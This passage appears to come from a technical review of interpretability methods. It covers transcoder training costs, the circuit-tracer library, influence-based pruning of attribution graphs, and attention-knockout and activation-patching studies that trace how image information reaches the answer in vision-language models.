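All of this requires trained transcoders, and the cross-layer kind is large. It has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, or about 17 times as many for 34 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training cost for two text models in Google's Gemma 2 series:

- For the 2-billion-parameter model, with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, about 210 hours on one H100 GPU.
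- For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, about 3,844 hours.

Both figures assume that the GPU reaches half its theoretical speed. Draye and colleagues have since reported an actual run, in which they trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with about a million features, on 300 million tokens. It took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours. A simple count of six operations per parameter per token comes close to both of Anthropic's estimates but gives only about 20 GPU hours for this run, so a real run may take several times as many GPU hours as estimated. The recorded activations for the run would have taken about 20 terabytes of storage, which compression reduced to about 4.

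Draye and colleagues also save computation by looking up decoder vectors only for active features. Google's release for Gemma 3 relied on similar techniques, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google needed specialised software for sparse data to keep computation growing linearly with the number of layers. The release, described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), includes per-layer transcoders for every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters. But the *Gemma Scope 2* model page lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, neither of which accepts images. Tracing an image through Gemma 3 with Google's transcoders therefore requires the per-layer kind, which gives longer paths.

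Some of this training may be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features account for over half of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so it is unclear how far they reflect the model. Keeping only the strongest neurons and training one small correction matrix preserved the model's original predictions better than using transcoders.

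That result only partly counts against the usual view that neurons make poor nodes. Weakly active neurons still respond to unrelated things, and neurons almost never picked out specific two-word phrases, while transcoder features picked out about three quarters of the phrases tested. Graphs built from neurons also traced less of the output back to the input than graphs built from Google's transcoders. However, neuron graphs need no compute-heavy training, and *ADAG* (2026) describes a faster program for computing them that can handle models spread over several GPUs.

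### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic did not release the software behind its graphs, so Hanna and colleagues wrote an open-source version called circuit-tracer. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, which keeps memory use close to that of the model alone. Gemma-2-2B needs a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. The 2025 paper covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

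Hanna and colleagues tested the library on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for Gemma-2-2B, features for Texas lay between Dallas and the answer. When they multiplied the activations of those features by −4 and raised a set of California features to ten times their original values, the top prediction changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). An intervention this strong confirms what the features do, but it doesn't test the size of any edge in the graph.

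The library has since grown. The page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion. Gemma 3 requires an experimental version of the code that is slower and uses more memory.

Memory savings do not reduce the number of backward passes, so the library also has a feature-node cap, a limit on how many features have their incoming edges computed. It follows a method that Ameisen and colleagues suggested for long prompts:

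1. Compute the incoming edges of the output nodes.
2. Use the edges found so far to estimate which unexplored features have the most influence on the output.
3. Compute the incoming edges of the top few, then update the estimates.
4. Stop when the number of explored features reaches the cap.

The default cap is 7,500 feature nodes, less than half of the 16,320 in the ten-token example. The cap can exclude a feature because its influence runs through features that the search has not yet explored.

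Users also limit the prompts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, set the cap at 8,192 features and skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters. Yang and colleagues kept the cap at 7,500 for prompts containing an image, and each graph took 20 minutes on an H100. That cap is less than 2% of the number of features that the otter photograph alone could supply.

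## March 2025: pruning a graph by influence on the output

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published an algorithm that ranks nodes by their influence on the output to prune an attribution graph, counting every path from a node to the output. Keeping the heaviest edges would be the simplest method, but an edge's weight measures only one node's direct effect on the next. One feature may strongly activate another that has no bearing on the output. A different feature may determine the output through a chain of later features, without a direct edge to it. Hanna and colleagues built the same pruning algorithm into circuit-tracer.

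### Adding up the paths

The steps are easiest to follow on a graph small enough to prune by hand. Two features, f1 and f2, feed one output with weights of 3 and 1. A layer earlier, g1 feeds f1 with a weight of 2, and g2 feeds f1 with a weight of −2 and f2 with a weight of 1. The algorithm scores the nodes as follows:

1. Write the edge weights into a square matrix, with one row per target and one column per source. Replace every weight with its absolute value, so −2 becomes 2.
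2. Divide each row by its sum, and call the result $A$. Each entry is now a source's share of the target's input. The output receives 0.75 from f1 and 0.25 from f2, f1 receives 0.5 each from g1 and g2, and f2 receives everything from g2.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to get its strength, and add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Take the totals for paths that end at the output. These are the influences.

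Matrix multiplication does the third step. The entries of $A^2$ are the summed strengths of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ cover three-step paths, and so on. The sum over every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The second equality holds because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. The series is finite because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no path can loop, and with 34 layers no path has more than 35 edges. This is true even when image tokens attend to one another in both directions, because those edges still lead to a later layer.

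In the small graph, the sum stops at $A^2$:

| Node | Strength of its paths to the output | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| g2 | 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 | 0.625 | 68.75% |
| g1 | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.375 | 87.5% |
| f2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |

g2 comes out ahead of f2, although it has no direct edge to the output.

A real graph usually has several output nodes. Hanna and colleagues include the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The algorithm multiplies a node's influence on each output by that output's probability and adds the results. A node with an influence of 0.5 on a token at 90% and 0.1 on a token at 5% scores 0.45 + 0.005 = 0.455, so the unlikely token barely affects the score.

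At this step, the published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities from the right. This gives zero for every node, because the rows of $B$ are targets and no path starts at an output. The probabilities have to multiply $B$ from the left, which agrees with the paper's main text.

The influences in the table add up to 2 because each row of $A$ sums to 1, so the nodes one step from the output share a total of 1, and so do the nodes two steps away. A contribution that travels through a long chain is counted at every node it passes. Covering 80% of the total influence is not the same as explaining 80% of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues interpret their thresholds that way only "very roughly speaking".

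At f1, the contributions of g1 and g2 cancel exactly, so f1 must be active because of the constant term in its input. The algorithm still gives each of them half of f1's influence because it uses absolute values. That seems reasonable, since removing either one would change f1. If the algorithm kept the signs, the two routes from g2 to the output would partly cancel (−0.375 + 0.25 = −0.125), and g2 would drop from second place to last.

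Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero, which would make the ranking ignore suppression. In that case, g1 would supply all of f1's input and score 0.75, and g2 would fall to 0.25.

### Cutting the nodes, then the edges

The first pruning step ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a threshold of 80% of the total influence. In the small graph, f1 and g2 cover 68.75%, and adding g1 brings the share to 87.5%. The step therefore keeps f1 and g2, and it also keeps g1 if the kept nodes must cover at least 80% rather than at most 80%.

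A difference of one node matters here, though it rarely does in a graph with hundreds of nodes. Under the "up to" rule, f1's only remaining input is g2, which suppresses it, so nothing in the pruned graph supports f1. The published pseudocode uses "up to" for nodes and "at least" for edges. Mazur and colleagues, who set separate thresholds for image and text, also use "at least" for edges.

Both versions delete f2, which removes the only path through which g2 supported the output. In the full graph, g2 both supports and suppresses the output, but in the pruned graph it only suppresses it.

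The algorithm then recomputes everything on the remaining nodes. Suppose that g1 was kept. With f2 gone, f1 supplies all of the output's remaining input, so its influence rises from 0.75 to 1. g1 and g2 now have an influence of 0.5 each, although g2's was much higher before f2 was removed. The new numbers leave out the quarter of the output's input that came from f2 and don't show that it is missing.

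The second cut removes edges. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = A_{u \to v} \times \text{influence}(v),$$

or the share of $v$'s input that comes from $u$, times the importance of $v$. An output node has no influence of its own, since nothing comes after it, so the algorithm uses the token's probability instead. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they cover 98% of the total. In the small graph the three remaining edges score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and all of them are needed.

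If g1 also had a direct edge to the output with a weight of 0.05, the same three nodes would survive the first cut. The edges would then score about 0.984, 0.492, 0.492 and 0.016. The first three cover 99.2% of the total, so the edge cut would remove the weak direct edge.

With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. These factors depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from the node cut. If the surviving nodes were as densely connected as the rest, the node cut would leave about a hundredth of the edges, and the edge cut would remove about four in five of those.

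Ameisen and colleagues write that their choice of thresholds, 80% and 98%, "is arbitrary", and that they set the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. These values have become circuit-tracer's defaults, although the code example in the library's paper uses 95% for edges.

### Testing influence against ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence in the graph is related to its importance in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than how strongly the feature was active.

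They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Some agreement is expected, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, because a direct effect in the graph is almost certain to appear in the experiment if the attention patterns stay frozen. The agreement is informative for longer paths, where another feature lies between the two.

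### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a model's computation a graph accounts for. Both range from 0 to 1 and count error nodes as unexplained.

The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens, averaged over the graph with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to the input tokens without ending at an error node.

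When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors, so the scores reflect the quarter of the influence missing from the small graph. If g1 and g2 are input tokens and f2 is an error, three quarters of the influence on the output leads back to the tokens, which gives a replacement score of 0.75. The completeness score is a weighted average of how much of each node is explained. The output has a weight of 1 and is 75% explained, and f1 has a weight of 0.75 and is fully explained, so the score is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86.

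Errors lower the replacement score more than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path. If a fifth of the input to every node came from errors, completeness would be 0.8 for a path of any length, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence would remain after tracing back two steps, and 0.41 after four. This helps explain why, on one prompt, the longer paths of per-layer transcoders lowered the replacement score (0.37, against 0.61 for the cross-layer version) much more than the completeness score (0.78, against 0.80).

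*Neuronpedia* displays versions of both scores for the part of a graph a user selects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them so that only features that belong to a group count as explained. A feature that nobody has interpreted therefore lowers the score, even if the transcoder found it.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four different node thresholds:

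| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes give a score of 0.58. The next 28 raise it by 0.12, but the last 99 add only 0.04. Someone who wants to read every node therefore has a good reason to stop at 55, but pruning and transcoder errors together then leave 30% of the weighted input to the graph's nodes unexplained. Heavy pruning should lower the replacement score more than this score, because deleting one node breaks every path through it.

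Neither score involves running the original model. A graph can score highly and still misdescribe how the model works if the transcoder's features perform a different computation from the neurons they replaced.

### How much the threshold decides

If the thresholds are arbitrary, it matters how much the result depends on them. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned each attribution graph several times. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B on short factual prompts, such as questions about capitals and simple arithmetic.

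One comparison used three settings: 60% for nodes with 95% for edges, the default 80% with 98%, and 90% with 99%. Of the edges that survived at least one setting, 2.5% survived all three and 73% survived only the loosest. Parekh reports that 625 edges survived all three, which implies about 7,000 edges at the default setting and 25,000 at the loosest. Slightly stricter thresholds would therefore cut the default graph to roughly one-eleventh of its size, and slightly looser ones would more than triple it.

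Those three graphs are nested, so they are at least consistent with one another. Parekh also tried nine settings that combined a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, or the reverse. On average, two of the resulting graphs shared only about a third of their combined edges (a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). Some of this disagreement is expected, because Parekh chose settings that differ in opposite directions, but a node threshold of 60% with an edge threshold of 99% isn't obviously less reasonable than 80% with 98%.

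Parekh's remedy is to report only the edges that survive every setting. This consensus graph was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the graphs, and with nine settings it retained 81% of the total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. To test whether its nodes matter in the model, Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer:

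- copying all the nodes in the union moved the logit by 34.2;
- copying the consensus nodes moved it by 19.4;
- copying the same number of random nodes moved it by 6.8;
- copying other nodes with similar influence moved it by 1.6.

The last figure is strange because, if influence is a good guide to importance, as Ameisen and colleagues found, nodes chosen for having similar influence should have done better than random ones. The test covered 20 prompts, so the result may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as settled. Parekh's stability score measures only robustness to the pruning settings, so an edge can survive all of them and still be an artefact of the transcoder.

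### Other rules for pruning

The simplest alternative is a fixed minimum weight. In the small graph, a minimum of 1.5 would keep the two edges into f1 and the edge from f1 to the output, and remove both edges that touch f2. This matches the "at least 80%" cut only because the weights happen to be on a similar scale. A weight of 2 may be nearly all of one feature's input and a negligible part of another's. A fixed minimum therefore tends to keep large edges between features that are irrelevant to the output, and to drop whole sections of the network where the weights are small. It also removes weak edges into the same node even if they add up to a strong effect.

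In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues offer a fixed minimum as an option, but their weights are better suited to one. Their method explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one, and each edge weight measures relevance to that preference rather than just the effect on the next node. They still recommend the fixed minimum only when weights are comparable across layers.

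For their own graphs, they sorted the edges between each pair of layers by absolute weight and kept the smallest set that reached 85% of the total. They also discarded nodes with a relevance below 0.01. Finally, they kept only the nodes with a path to the model's last layer at the last token position.

The small graph shows how this differs from pruning by influence. With a share of 80%, the rule keeps both edges into the output (3 and 1), because the larger one is only 75% of their total. Between the g's and the f's, the two edges of size 2 make up exactly 80% of the total, so the rule deletes the edge from g2 to f2. The node f2 stays because it still leads to the output, but it no longer has any incoming edges to explain it.

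Because each pair of layers has its own quota, this rule preserves structure at every depth, including early layers where weights are small. The disadvantage is that it also keeps 85% of the weight for a pair of layers that contributes almost nothing to the output. The final step removes every node that doesn't lead to the output, but it can leave nodes that can't be traced back to the input.

*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, also adds up paths of every length with a matrix inverse, but it prunes edges before nodes, the reverse of Anthropic's order. It prunes edges by a cumulative threshold, then removes any node with no outgoing edges left. This keeps nodes with one strong edge but could remove a node with many weak edges, even though their sum might have been enough to keep it if nodes had been pruned first.

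### Expanding the most influential nodes first

Anthropic's pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, so most of the backward passes for a full graph are run for features that are later discarded. Adaptive construction, which circuit-tracer uses to cap the number of feature nodes, avoids this waste by exploring the most influential features first.

Influence on the output depends on all the paths, but most paths are unknown when the search starts. The search therefore treats every unexplored feature as an error node and updates the ranking as it finds more edges.

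In the small graph, the first pass finds the edges into the output, which give f1 an influence of 0.75 and f2 an influence of 0.25. The search explores f1 next and finds g1 and g2, which have 0.375 each and so rank above f2. If the budget allows three features, the search explores f1, g1 and g2, then stops. It never finds the edge from g2 to f2, so it leaves g2's influence at 0.375 instead of the true 0.625.

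This error can only make an estimate too low, because exploring another feature can add paths but cannot remove any. Each estimate therefore rises as the search continues. A feature with one strong route to the output is likely to reach the top of the list early. The risk of underestimation is greater for a feature that acts through many intermediate features, each too weak for the search to explore. Its estimate may stay close to zero even if its routes add up to a large influence.

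Exploring one feature per round keeps the ranking up to date but gives up the speed of batched passes. With circuit-tracer's default batch size of 256, it takes 30 batches to reach the default cap of 7,500 features. If the search updated its ranking only between batches, it would choose the first 256 features by their direct edges to the output, with no information about longer paths.

A researcher can recover a pruned node by loosening the threshold and recalculating from the stored edges, but an unexplored feature has no stored incoming edges to use.

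## 2023 to 2026: tracing image information by blocking attention and patching activations

A graph with three nodes, none of them features, is enough to find out whether information from a photograph goes straight to a multimodal model's answer or passes through the words of the question first. One node represents all the image tokens, another all the question tokens, and the third the last token, where the model produces its answer. When the image comes before the question, the edges run from image to question, image to last token, and question to last token. Researchers test these edges by intervening in the original model, so they don't need transcoders or backward passes.

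Grouping positions keeps the number of experiments small. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) counts one extra forward pass for every layer and position tested. Testing the 256 image tokens separately at all 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B would take 8,704 passes, while testing them as one group would take 34. An image with 2,000 tokens would also need 34 passes if its tokens were grouped, although each pass would take longer.

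### Causal tracing of BLIP

The earliest such experiments on a vision-language model used BLIP. Its question encoder reads the image through cross-attention (attention from text positions to a separate set of image vectors), and its decoder generates the answer. Gemma 3 instead puts image tokens into the text sequence.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted causal tracing, a method from text models, to BLIP. They ran the model three times on each question:

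1. In the clean run, they stored the state of every question token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they multiplied the image's 577 vectors by random noise, so that BLIP gave a wrong answer.
3. In the patched run, they corrupted the image again but overwrote the state of one token at one layer with its clean version.

The score for that layer $L$ and token $T$ is the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

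$$\Gamma_{L,T} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the score is 0.5. Palit and colleagues traced only questions about colour, because BLIP answered 80% of those correctly but only 26% of questions about locations. On average over 200 questions, restoring a state in the question encoder had little effect before the last of its 12 layers. In the decoder, restoring a state had much effect only in the last three layers.

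Palit and colleagues suggested that either BLIP processes the image and the text separately until the end, or its final layers override what the earlier ones computed. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the question encoder receives the image again at every layer. A clean state restored at layer 3 mixes with the corrupted image from layer 4 onward, whereas one restored at the last layer reaches the decoder intact. The experiment could therefore miss early processing even if the model depended on it.

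Later work has extended the method to models that put image tokens into the text sequence. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all visual tokens and restores one component at a time. It covers four model families and uses separate code for each because the image enters each one differently.

### Blocking an edge with attention knockout

Attention knockout removes an edge instead of restoring a node. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to find out how text models recall facts. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied it to questions about images. Their procedure was as follows:

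1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p_1$ of its answer.
2. Choose a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, such as the image tokens and the question tokens.
3. In a window of neighbouring layers, add $-\infty$ to every attention score from a position in $T$ to a position in $S$. The softmax, the function that turns scores into weights summing to 1, then gives those positions a weight of zero.
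4. Run the model again, record the new probability $p_2$ of the same answer, and compute the relative change, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$.
5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

A fall from 0.9 to 0.36 is a change of −60%. Testing three edges this way in a 40-layer model takes 120 forward passes per question, plus the normal run. A feature graph of a ten-token text prompt could need over 16,000 backward passes.

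Knockout removes the source and also increases the head's attention to everything else, because the remaining weights must still sum to 1. If a head gave 40% of its attention to the image and 60% to text, blocking the image raises the text's share to 100%.

Information can also bypass a blocked edge through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this in an experiment that blocked the answer position from attending to the question. Tokens between the two, such as punctuation, could still attend to the question and pass its content to the answer position. A small drop after a knockout therefore shows only that the model can work without the direct edge.

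### Two stages in the LLaVA models

Zhang and colleagues tested four models from the LLaVA family, which join a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used 5,525 questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs. The questions fell into six categories, including materials, spatial relations ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?") and things that two objects had in common. The researchers analyzed only questions that the model had answered correctly, and they blocked attention in nine layers at a time.

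The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Blocking the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on questions about where an object was. Blocking it from attending to the question lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image caused the biggest drops. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the window of blocked layers was centred on layers 0 to 4. There was a second drop when the window was around layer 10, of about 21% in four of the six categories and less in the other two.

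To find out what information moved at each depth, Zhang and colleagues used GQA's object bounding boxes to separate the image tokens that covered the objects in the question from all the others. In the lowest layers, blocking the other tokens hurt the model's answers more than blocking the object tokens, but around layer 10 the reverse was true. They conclude that the question tokens receive general information about the whole scene first, and details of the relevant objects later. The middle layers then pass the combined information to the last token.

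The evidence for the later stage is stronger. The objects in a question usually cover a small part of the photograph, so blocking "the other tokens" tends to cut many more connections. A large early drop could therefore come partly from disrupting the question tokens at the start of their processing, rather than from withholding a description of the scene. In the later stage, blocking the smaller group did more harm, so the number of connections can't explain that result.

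Several checks in the supplement support this pattern. Zhang and colleagues varied the window from 1 to 15 layers and found the same order of events, although the two drops merged as the window grew. The model built on Llama 3 showed only one drop when they blocked the whole image, but splitting the image tokens revealed the two stages again. Because tokens with unusually large vectors may hold information about the whole image rather than their own patch, they also tried removing these tokens, about three of the 576 in each image, and the results hardly changed.

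They also looked at which words received the information. For questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", the later transfer went mostly to the correct option rather than the wrong one. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found something similar for video. They gave two models 16 frames from each video and a choice between two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one slightly altered. Visual information entered mainly at the words of the two descriptions, and nouns played an important part. Because they blocked attention in all layers at once, the result is better evidence about which words receive the information than about which layers are involved.

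If the transfer is over by the middle layers, the model should not need the image tokens after that. Zhang and colleagues deleted them from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Their questions had about 2,000 image tokens for every 11 question tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on six datasets, and the model took about 40% less time to answer. This suggests a graph could leave out the later image positions too. However, a model may use those positions when they are present, even if it can answer without them.

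### Reading the image directly or through the question

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question carries the visual information in all their tasks. An earlier knockout study by Neo and colleagues had found that when models recognise objects, the last position takes information directly from the image tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tried to resolve the disagreement by patching activations between two undamaged images.

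Each of their pairs used the same question with two images that had different answers, and they kept only pairs for which the model had answered both versions correctly. While the model processed the original image, they replaced the states of one group of tokens (the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token) with those from the other image, at a single layer or at all layers. If the answer changed to fit the other image, the model had used the information in that group.

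Salazar and colleagues tested three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object was relative to another, and saying where an object was in the picture. Each task had a synthetic version with coloured shapes and a version with more natural images. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B when the prompt asked for a single word without listing options. For the second column, they patched all the question tokens at every layer and measured the share of answers that followed these tokens rather than the image. The next two columns give changes in accuracy after knockouts across all layers. For the last column, they replaced the image with random noise and restored only the question tokens from the original run.

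| Task and images | Answers that followed the question tokens | Change after blocking image to last token | Change after blocking image to question | Accuracy with a noise image and restored question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, synthetic | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Naming, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points | 81.9% |
| Relations, synthetic | 98% | 0 | −10.5 points | 100% |
| Relations, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points | 94.9% |
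| Position, synthetic | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Position, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points | 95.8% |

The patching results differed by task. When the model named an object, visual information passed directly from the image tokens to the last token, but for relations between objects it went through the question tokens. For questions about position, it took the direct route for a single shape on a white background and went through the question tokens for natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene, the model first has to find the object.

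When the prompt listed the possible answers, the information needed to name an object began to pass through the question tokens. Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL used the same routes as the 4-billion-parameter version.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for colours in nine models, using pairs such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Patching only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of the answers, while patching only the image tokens had the full effect in the three larger variants. The patches covered a single layer, so they could have missed a transfer to the text tokens at later layers.

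Blocking the direct route did not harm naming, even though patching showed that the model normally used it. As the last column shows, the question tokens already held enough visual information for the model to fall back on. The knockout columns alone would therefore give a misleading picture of which route the model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do without and what it normally uses. The same distinction applies to ablation tests of attribution graphs, because the model may still have used a path even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

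The fallback also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues could delete the late image tokens without losing accuracy, but the models themselves also seem to differ. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy on naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. The same knockout had no effect on Qwen3-VL-4B. The drop in LLaVA agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in their LLaVA models, but it is hard to reconcile with Salazar and colleagues' report that patching revealed broadly the same routes in LLaVA as in Qwen.

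Salazar and colleagues did not block or patch special tokens, such as the markers that open and close a user's turn. Some visual information may pass through these tokens, which could be why stopping the last position from attending to the question tokens had so little effect. Researchers therefore have to establish the route visual information takes for each model, task and prompt. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from the literature that most studies place the transfer to text in the early or middle layers, but that the path varies.

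Feature graphs have to allow for both routes. When the question tokens carry the visual information, a feature at a text position may represent information from the image. A graph can therefore have many text nodes and few image nodes even if the model used the image. The image nodes may be further back from the output, where the search for edges is more likely to stop before reaching them.

### Do images and text use the same circuits?

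Tracing image information through the question doesn't show which parts of the model process it there. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts using much smaller nodes, each a single attention head or MLP neuron at one token position. They wanted to know why models often do worse on an image than on a text with the same content.

Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B each performed five tasks, and each task had a text version and an image version. For counting, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of the same kinds of objects, followed by a question about how many there were of one kind. The other tasks were arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

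Testing every component separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each one's effect with integrated gradients, as in component-level circuit discovery. They ranked the components and kept the smallest set that reached faithfulness above 80%. To measure faithfulness, they replaced all the other components' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer, and checked how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The circuits contained between 1% and 20% of the components, and the circuit for the image version was never smaller than the one for the text version.

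Nikankin and colleagues then divided each circuit by position into the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question and the last token. They measured the overlap between the image and text circuits as a Jaccard similarity, adjusted so that random circuits of the same size would score zero. Because no image token corresponds to a particular word, they ignored position within the data and compared only the heads and neurons. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, and averaged 18% overall.

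Circuits that share few components can still perform similar computations. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping components between the image and text circuits, for example by putting the image circuit's question components into the text circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped components at the question or the last token, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped the data components. The model therefore processes images and text differently at the data positions, then uses partly different components to perform similar computations.

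The swaps are more convincing than the overlap figures. When Bhaskar and colleagues searched repeatedly for a circuit for a single text task, they found circuits that differed in many of their edges, so 100% overlap is probably not a realistic standard even for the same task.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the vectors at image positions became more similar to the vectors for the equivalent text as they moved through the layers. In their view this happens too late, because the question tokens have already read the image by then. They tested the idea with back-patching:

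1. Run the model and record the states of all the image tokens in one to five neighbouring layers, in the upper half of the network.
2. Run it again with the same image, and put the recorded states into earlier layers.
3. Let the model continue from there to its answer.

For counting in Gemma-3-12B, the best result came from moving states from around layer 36 to around layer 5. On average across all models and tasks, back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for mood in Pixtral. Repeating back-patching several times usually made the results worse.

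These figures are for the best pair of layers in each case, so they may be somewhat high. The extra processing could also have helped by itself, so Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions as a control. The states there already resemble text, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of the settings. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The timing of the image processing therefore seems to matter, but about two thirds of the gap remains unexplained.

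### From groups to features and regions

Grouped graphs have clear advantages over feature graphs for questions about the route and depth of visual information. The experiments run on the original model, whose attention patterns can change in response, whereas attribution graphs hold those patterns fixed. Grouped graphs also need far less compute. Salazar and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, which covered three model families and over 5,000 questions about natural images, took a few GPU-days. Computing one attribution graph for each of those questions would take about 75 GPU-days at the 20 minutes per graph that Yang and colleagues reported.

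The grouped graphs reveal much less about content. If blocking the image tokens lowers the probability of "otter", the information could concern the fur, the whiskers or the water. Pairs of images that differ in only one property can narrow this down. When Salazar and colleagues changed the shape of an object but kept its colour and position, any effect of patching had to come from the shape. But a researcher has to choose the property in advance, and photographs differ in many ways that nobody thought to test. Feature graphs can suggest possibilities that the researcher didn't plan to test.

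Finding the relevant region is also difficult. Separating object tokens from other tokens requires bounding boxes and assumes that each token mainly describes its own part of the picture. Attention weights are not a reliable substitute because background tokens known as sinks absorb a large share of the attention to the image (*Read Together, Answer Apart*, 2026). *Where To Look?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which measures the causal effect of each vision token and then checks whether tokens with larger effects overlap more with the target object's bounding box. This test requires a separate score for every token and layer, so it needs more computation than the grouped graphs do.

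## From the vision encoder through the connector to the language model

An attribution graph that traces "otter" back to an image token stops where the photograph enters the language model. The main reason seems to be practical. The graphs need transcoders for their feature nodes, and Yang et al. and Damianos et al. trained transcoders only for the language model's MLPs. The method also came from text models, where no earlier computation produces the input vectors.

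Yang and colleagues gave the model a photograph of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model answered 5. In the graph, a feature representing both the look of a hand and the number five linked the image tokens to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six, or for six objects. The model does have features for groups of three objects, so some information about number gets through the encoder. The researchers suspect that the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger clearly, but allow that the language model may have ignored it. The graph has no nodes inside the encoder, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The model may also have had a feature for six that the search or the pruning missed.

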